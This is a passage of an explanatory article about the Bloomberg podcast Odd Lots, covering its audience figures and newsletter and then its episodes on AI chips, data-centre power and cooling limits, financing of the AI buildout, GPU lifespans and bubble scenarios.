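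These are the company's own numbers, and a download doesn't necessarily mean that someone listened. An average of 1.5 million downloads a month over six months makes 9 million in total. With a 52 per cent increase between the quarters, that means about 3.6 million in the first and 5.4 million in the second. Subtracting April leaves an average of just under 1.5 million for May and June, compared with about 1.2 million a month before the tariffs. Most of the increase disappeared after April, but downloads remained above their earlier level.

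April's total also averages about 109,000 downloads per episode. At two or three episodes a week, the first quarter's average would have been between 90,000 and 140,000. So the record probably came mainly from publishing about twice as many episodes, rather than from a much larger audience for each one. That is still impressive, because listeners could easily have skipped half of them. These averages are rough because people also download old episodes.

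### The newsletter, the awards and the stage

The newsletter existed by March 2023, when Alloway mentioned it to Rines's listeners. It was still weekly in early 2025, according to Bloomberg's episode notes. Bloomberg later advertised it in the notes as "now delivered every weekday", but offered it "each week" again in those for the tomato episode in June 2026. Either Bloomberg had cut it back or someone had reused an old description. Only paying Bloomberg.com subscribers can get the newsletter, so it gives Bloomberg a way to turn some listeners of the free podcast into customers. The show also has a group on Discord, an online chat service, where listeners can talk to each other.

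Weisenthal thinks the show also benefits Bloomberg by introducing many young people to the company. He told Hoffman that people write to say they started listening in high school and now have their first finance internship or job. Some of them may one day work at firms that rent Bloomberg's terminals, though he admitted he could only speculate about what the company wanted from the podcast.

Sources differ on the show's record at the Webby Awards, which honour work on the internet. Wikipedia reports a nomination for 2022, while the awards' own site, the better authority for the 2023 honour, lists Odd Lots as an honoree that year, a lesser distinction than a nomination.

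In spring 2026 the hosts took Odd Lots to Wilton's Music Hall in London for what Bloomberg called its first show outside the United States. Weisenthal recognised people in the audience he had known on Twitter around 2012. The conversation on stage covered US trade policy as farmers around the world saw it, the United Arab Emirates' departure from the oil producers' group OPEC, and why hard cheese was about to become more difficult to buy.

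## How did Odd Lots come to cover AI?

Odd Lots came to AI through computer chips. In *Inside the Battle for Chips That Will Power Artificial Intelligence*, an episode from 8 May 2023, the hosts interviewed Stacy Rasgon, who covers chipmakers for the research firm Bernstein. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November. Weisenthal said that everyone had been talking about AI except the hosts, and that he could not recall the show ever doing "an actual AI episode".

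Alloway said AI fitted into "classic Odd Lots lore" because it runs on semiconductors, and she expected the episode with Rasgon to be the first of many on AI. Weisenthal thought the show had started covering chips in early 2021, also with Rasgon as the guest. He had known Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, as a maker of graphics cards for video games and then for cryptocurrency mining.

Odd Lots had run at least one earlier episode about AI. Bloomberg's *Two Researchers Explain How Quants Are Going To Revolutionize Long-Term Investing* (2017) featured the investor John Alberg and Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. They had trained neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, to forecast what companies would report a year later, and ranked shares by those forecast results relative to each company's current value. Forecasting share prices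 directly had worked less well because price patterns changed over time. Weisenthal may have forgotten the episode, or not counted it because it was about using AI to pick shares. In 2023 the hosts wanted to know who would make money from AI itself, and what it ran on.

### What does $80 million buy?

Drawing video game graphics means doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks need much the same arithmetic, so a graphics processing unit, or GPU, suits them better than an ordinary processor, which does more of its work one step at a time. The AI industry calls this processing power "compute", and often uses the same word for the chips and data centres that supply it.

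Rasgon asked the hosts to imagine a box with a billion knobs that has to recognise pictures of cats. To train it, someone feeds in labelled pictures and adjusts the knobs until the box usually gets the answer right. Then the knobs stay where they are, and people use the box on new pictures, which is called inference. The model behind ChatGPT had 175 billion knobs, or parameters. Alloway suggested that the technology was "learning as it goes along". Rasgon explained that it learned from a fixed set of data, and its makers had to retrain it if they added more.

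Rasgon then estimated that training ChatGPT once cost $80 million. He had heard that it took about 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, which cost around $8,000 each at the time. But $80 million is the price of the chips, and the owner still has them when training ends. Rasgon made the same point a few minutes later, when he said that a company retraining its model every two weeks would already have the equipment. Its 25 or so training runs a year would therefore not cost $80 million each.

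Rasgon himself calculated that only 3,000 or 4,000 chips were needed, which would cost $24 million to $32 million. Both counts could be right, because fewer chips can do the same work in more time. He put the whole job at 300 sextillion (3 × 10²³) operations. If each chip performs 30 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would finish in about 12 days and 3,500 chips in about 33. If the chips last four years, either run would use up only about $600,000 of their value. Electricity, buildings, networking, staff and failed attempts would cost extra.

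Weisenthal said $80 million didn't seem like much, since plenty of companies could afford it. Rasgon agreed and said the bigger market would be inference, because a company's computing bill grows with every question people ask. His figure of 400 quadrillion operations for a typical answer looks much too high. A model of this kind does roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a 500-token answer from a model with 175 billion parameters takes about 175 trillion operations, roughly 1/2,000 of his figure.

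His conclusion still holds at the lower, corrected figure, where 1.7 billion answers need as much computing as the entire training run. Rasgon put Google's traffic at about 10 billion searches a day, and a chatbot that busy would give 1.7 billion answers in around four hours.

Nvidia announced excellent results soon after the episode came out. In July, the hosts joked that they had been about two weeks early, and Alloway said she was happy with that.

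### A quarter of the floor

Odd Lots returned to AI twice in four days that July. In *Josh Wolfe on Where Investors Will Make Money in AI*, Wolfe, a venture capitalist, discussed whether the winners would be big technology companies, start-ups, or whoever had the best data or the most computing power. *How to Build the Ultimate GPU Cloud to Power AI*, released on 20 July, featured Brannin McBee, a co-founder of CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs to AI companies. When Weisenthal asked whether he and Alloway could ring Nvidia and buy chips if an investor gave them $100 million, McBee said they would have a huge problem.

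Alloway asked what AI infrastructure looked like and how it differed from that of earlier technology projects. McBee said CoreWeave followed Nvidia's designs and rented space in highly reliable buildings with backup power and internet connections. Weisenthal then asked whether such buildings had room for more chips, and McBee said the difficulty was electricity. GPU equipment uses about four times as much power per square foot as the equipment in older data centres. In his example, a 10,000-square-foot room has 100 units of power, or one for every 100 square feet. GPUs need four, so they use up the supply after 2,500 square feet, and the rest of the floor stays empty unless the owner can bring in another 300 units.

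Even the occupied quarter may not get enough cooling. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the builders designed the cooling to remove heat evenly from the whole room, but now all of it comes from one part of the floor. McBee said only some American data centres could cope with this or adapt quickly. A company could therefore own sought-after chips and have nowhere to run them. McBee said the shortage of suitable space had emerged in the previous eight weeks.

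Training a large model also means constantly moving huge amounts of data between chips. Servers in older data centres mostly exchanged short messages, so ordinary network cables were good enough. CoreWeave's customers typically asked for 16,000 GPUs, or 2,000 servers with eight in each. Connecting them took 48,000 separate links and more than 500 miles of fibre-optic cable.

A year earlier, CoreWeave could order servers and have them running in four to six weeks. By July 2023 it was telling customers who wanted 4,000 GPUs to wait until the first or second quarter of 2024. McBee expected demand to grow much more. He estimated that a company that had trained a model on 10,000 chips would need about a million within two years to serve its users, roughly as many as all the big cloud companies combined would have by the end of 2023. He had an obvious interest in predicting a shortage of the chips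 he was renting out, but his logic is the same as Rasgon's.

### Crypto miners and Nvidia

Alloway had been curious about cryptocurrency miners since the Rasgon episode. Miners earn digital coins by running computers around the clock, and many had bought GPUs to do this. In the episode's introduction, she joked to Weisenthal about buying a bankrupt mine for its chips, and later she asked Rasgon seriously whether it would work. He said it was possible in theory but prohibitive, because the miners had mostly used gaming chips.

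At the end of that episode, she said a lot of AI's vocabulary reminded her of crypto, citing "AI winter" and "crypto winter". The resemblance is weak evidence of hype, since researchers were talking about AI winters decades before Bitcoin existed. She made a stronger point when she said she could see people moving from crypto into AI, and wondered how much of the excitement was hype. Weisenthal replied that he used ChatGPT almost every day and had never needed a blockchain, the shared record that cryptocurrencies run on. Alloway agreed, and added that how quickly people had taken up ChatGPT "kind of speaks for itself".

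CoreWeave was itself a crypto company that had moved into AI. It started mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum in about 2017 and later ran more than 50,000 GPUs. Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022. Before McBee came on, Alloway had wondered aloud how much of the miners' interest in AI was "desperation" and how much was a real business opportunity. When she asked him about CoreWeave's change of business, he said that very little of the old equipment would be useful. A miner loses little if a cheap chip is down 2 to 5 per cent of the time, but AI customers measure acceptable downtime in thousandths of a per cent. Alloway said she had seen estimates that 5 to 15 per cent of the equipment could be reused.

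She also asked McBee whether CoreWeave depended on special access to Nvidia's chips. He came close to agreeing, saying that CoreWeave had earned Nvidia's confidence by getting new chips to customers within months, faster than its larger rivals, and that this had given it "fantastic access". Alloway then asked what would happen to his business if another chipmaker, such as AMD, caught up. McBee said CoreWeave could run other chips, but its customers overwhelmingly wanted Nvidia's because AI developers had spent years working with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Rasgon had made the same argument in May, when Alloway said she hadn't realised how important the software was.

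After the CoreWeave interview, Alloway wondered how quickly the big cloud companies could adapt and how well Nvidia could protect its lead. She also thought she should have asked whether there were enough workers to build and convert the data centres.

In July 2023 Alloway put CoreWeave's value at about $2 billion. When it listed on the Nasdaq in March 2025, it was worth around ten times that. McBee had told Alloway that converting a crypto site into a proper data centre would be extremely challenging, but Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner, later converted several of its sites to house CoreWeave's GPUs. CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific for about $9 billion in shares in July 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down that October. The miners' old chips were nearly useless for AI, but their buildings already had large power connections, which had become hard to get.

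### Who lends the money?

The Odd Lots hosts moved from asking mostly who could get chips in 2023 to asking who was paying for them by late 2025. The October 2025 episode *James van Geelen on the Next Phase of the AI Buildout* featured the founder of Citrini Research, who had visited a huge data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. They discussed the increasingly complicated ways companies were financing such projects, and whether AI was in a bubble.

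Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, was sure that AI was a bubble. In Odd Lots' *Why Paul Kedrosky Says AI Is Like Every Bubble*, from November, he argued that AI combined the features of every previous bubble: a property boom, a technology boom, exotic financing and talk of government bailouts. OpenAI's finance chief had recently alarmed investors by raising the possibility of a government backstop.

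Odd Lots had also covered the politics of AI. In the episode *The Big Gulf AI Deal That's Divided the White House*, the Bloomberg reporter Mackenzie Hawkins discussed American plans to send advanced chips to the Gulf. Supporters thought the deals would give American technology a foothold in the region, and opponents feared that some of it would leak to China.

By December, Odd Lots had devoted an episode to the financing, *This Is What It Takes to Get a Data Center Financed*, in which Travis Wofford, a partner at the law firm Baker Botts, explained who puts up money at each stage of a project. Data centres are awkward to finance because they are partly property and partly advanced technology, and some also have their own power stations. Many communities don't want them nearby.

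According to *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a guide for investors by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, most of the money for data centres comes through off-balance-sheet structures. Typically, a technology company sets up a separate company, which borrows the money to build the data centre. The technology company then pays it rent, which goes to the lenders. Because the debt belongs to the new company, the technology company looks less indebted than if it had borrowed the money itself.

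Meta, which owns Facebook, did this with Hyperion, a data centre already under construction. The blogger DSHR (2025) describes the deal in *Mind The GAAP*, using reporting by Jonathan Weil. Meta kept 20 per cent of the project, and funds run by Blue Owl, an investment manager, took the other 80 per cent. A company on Blue Owl's side then sold $27.3 billion of bonds. Meta will rent the data centre from 2029 for an initial four years and can renew every four years, up to a total of 20. It has guaranteed that the bondholders will get back what they are owed if it leaves early.

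Weil thought Meta's accounting strained credibility. Meta can keep the debt off its books only if it isn't reasonably certain to renew the lease and probably won't have to pay the guarantee. But a higher chance of leaving also makes Meta more likely to have to pay the guarantee.

DSHR says the arrangement will also cost Meta $6.5 billion more over 20 years than ordinary Meta bonds would, and attributes this to an interest rate one percentage point higher. One point on $27.3 billion for 20 years is about $5.5 billion, so the rate difference must be slightly more than one point.

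Investors were more worried about Oracle, a database company that was borrowing heavily to build data centres. Credit default swaps, which Alloway had covered at the FT, made the worry easy to measure. In November 2025 the annual cost of five-year insurance on Oracle's debt reached $1.25 per $100, the highest in three years. If lenders would lose $60 of each $100 in a default, that price implied a chance of default that was still low, at roughly 2 per cent a year.

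On 4 December Odd Lots released an episode called *AI Can Tell Us Something About Credit Market Weakness*. But only two of the 11 full episodes Bloomberg released between 22 November and 12 December 2025 had AI or data centres in the title. Others were about cattle ranchers, credit card rates and Microsoft Excel.

### How long does a chip last?

Around the end of November 2025, Alloway wrote an Odd Lots newsletter called *AI Can Cook the Entire Market Now*. According to DSHR, she was responding to an outage at CME, the Chicago exchange operator, after one of its data centres overheated. The headline puns on the overheating, but one cooling failure doesn't show that AI can bring down the whole market, or even that AI chips contributed to this outage.

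In the newsletter, Alloway reprinted part of the Kedrosky interview. Kedrosky argued that chips used for training wear out quickly because they run hot, at full power, all day, every day. He compared buying one second-hand to buying a used car without asking whether its owner had raced it at Le Mans or only driven it to church on Sundays. He thought such a chip might last about two years, or perhaps only 18 months. Alloway evidently thought his estimate worth repeating, but she didn't necessarily share it.

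In 2023, McBee had given the hosts a very different figure, six to eight years. He expected a chip to train models for its first two or three years and run them for the next four or five.

How long chips last matters a lot to anyone lending against them. Suppose a company buys $100 of chips and earns $30 a year from them after paying for electricity and staff. If the chips last seven years, they lose about $14 of value a year, and the company makes a profit of $16. If they last two years, they lose $50 a year, and the company loses $20. In either case, the company can report the $16 profit for a while, because it chooses the lifespan it uses in its accounts.

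Neither man was neutral, since McBee's business depended on chips lasting and Kedrosky was arguing that AI was a bubble. McBee at least ran thousands of GPUs, whereas the passage Alloway reprinted gives a vivid comparison but no failure rates. But even a working chip can lose its value if newer ones do the same job much more cheaply. Rasgon had said in 2023 that Nvidia's latest chips already cost much less per query than the V100s from two generations earlier.

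The buildings may age quickly too. DSHR notes that a rack of Nvidia's equipment used about 140 kilowatts in 2025, and that the company planned racks for 2027 that would use 600 kilowatts, more than four times as much. A data centre built for the 2025 racks could power only enough of the new ones to fill less than a quarter of its floor, which is the problem McBee described in 2023.

### What if AI works too well?

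Van Geelen returned to the show in early 2026, after co-writing an article called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It imagined a near future in which AI became good enough to put many office workers out of a job, causing a deep recession and then a financial crisis. He presented this as a scenario, not a prediction. The article spread widely, drew a response from the trading firm Citadel Securities, and probably contributed to a fall in share prices in the last week of February.

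Van Geelen's scenario is almost the reverse of Kedrosky's, in which lenders lose money because AI earns too little to repay what companies borrowed to build it. In van Geelen's, AI does everything its makers promised, and the damage comes because the people it replaces can no longer spend as they did or, presumably, keep up with their own loans. An investor would find it hard to hedge against both, since good news about AI makes van Geelen's scenario more likely and Kedrosky's less likely.

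Later guests included the economist Alex Imas, who discussed how economists think about AI, and the investor Anjney Midha, who spoke in June 2026 about making compute cheaper. In 2023, Rasgon had welcomed falling costs because he expected them to bring in more users, but they are less welcome to lenders whose loans are secured by older chips.
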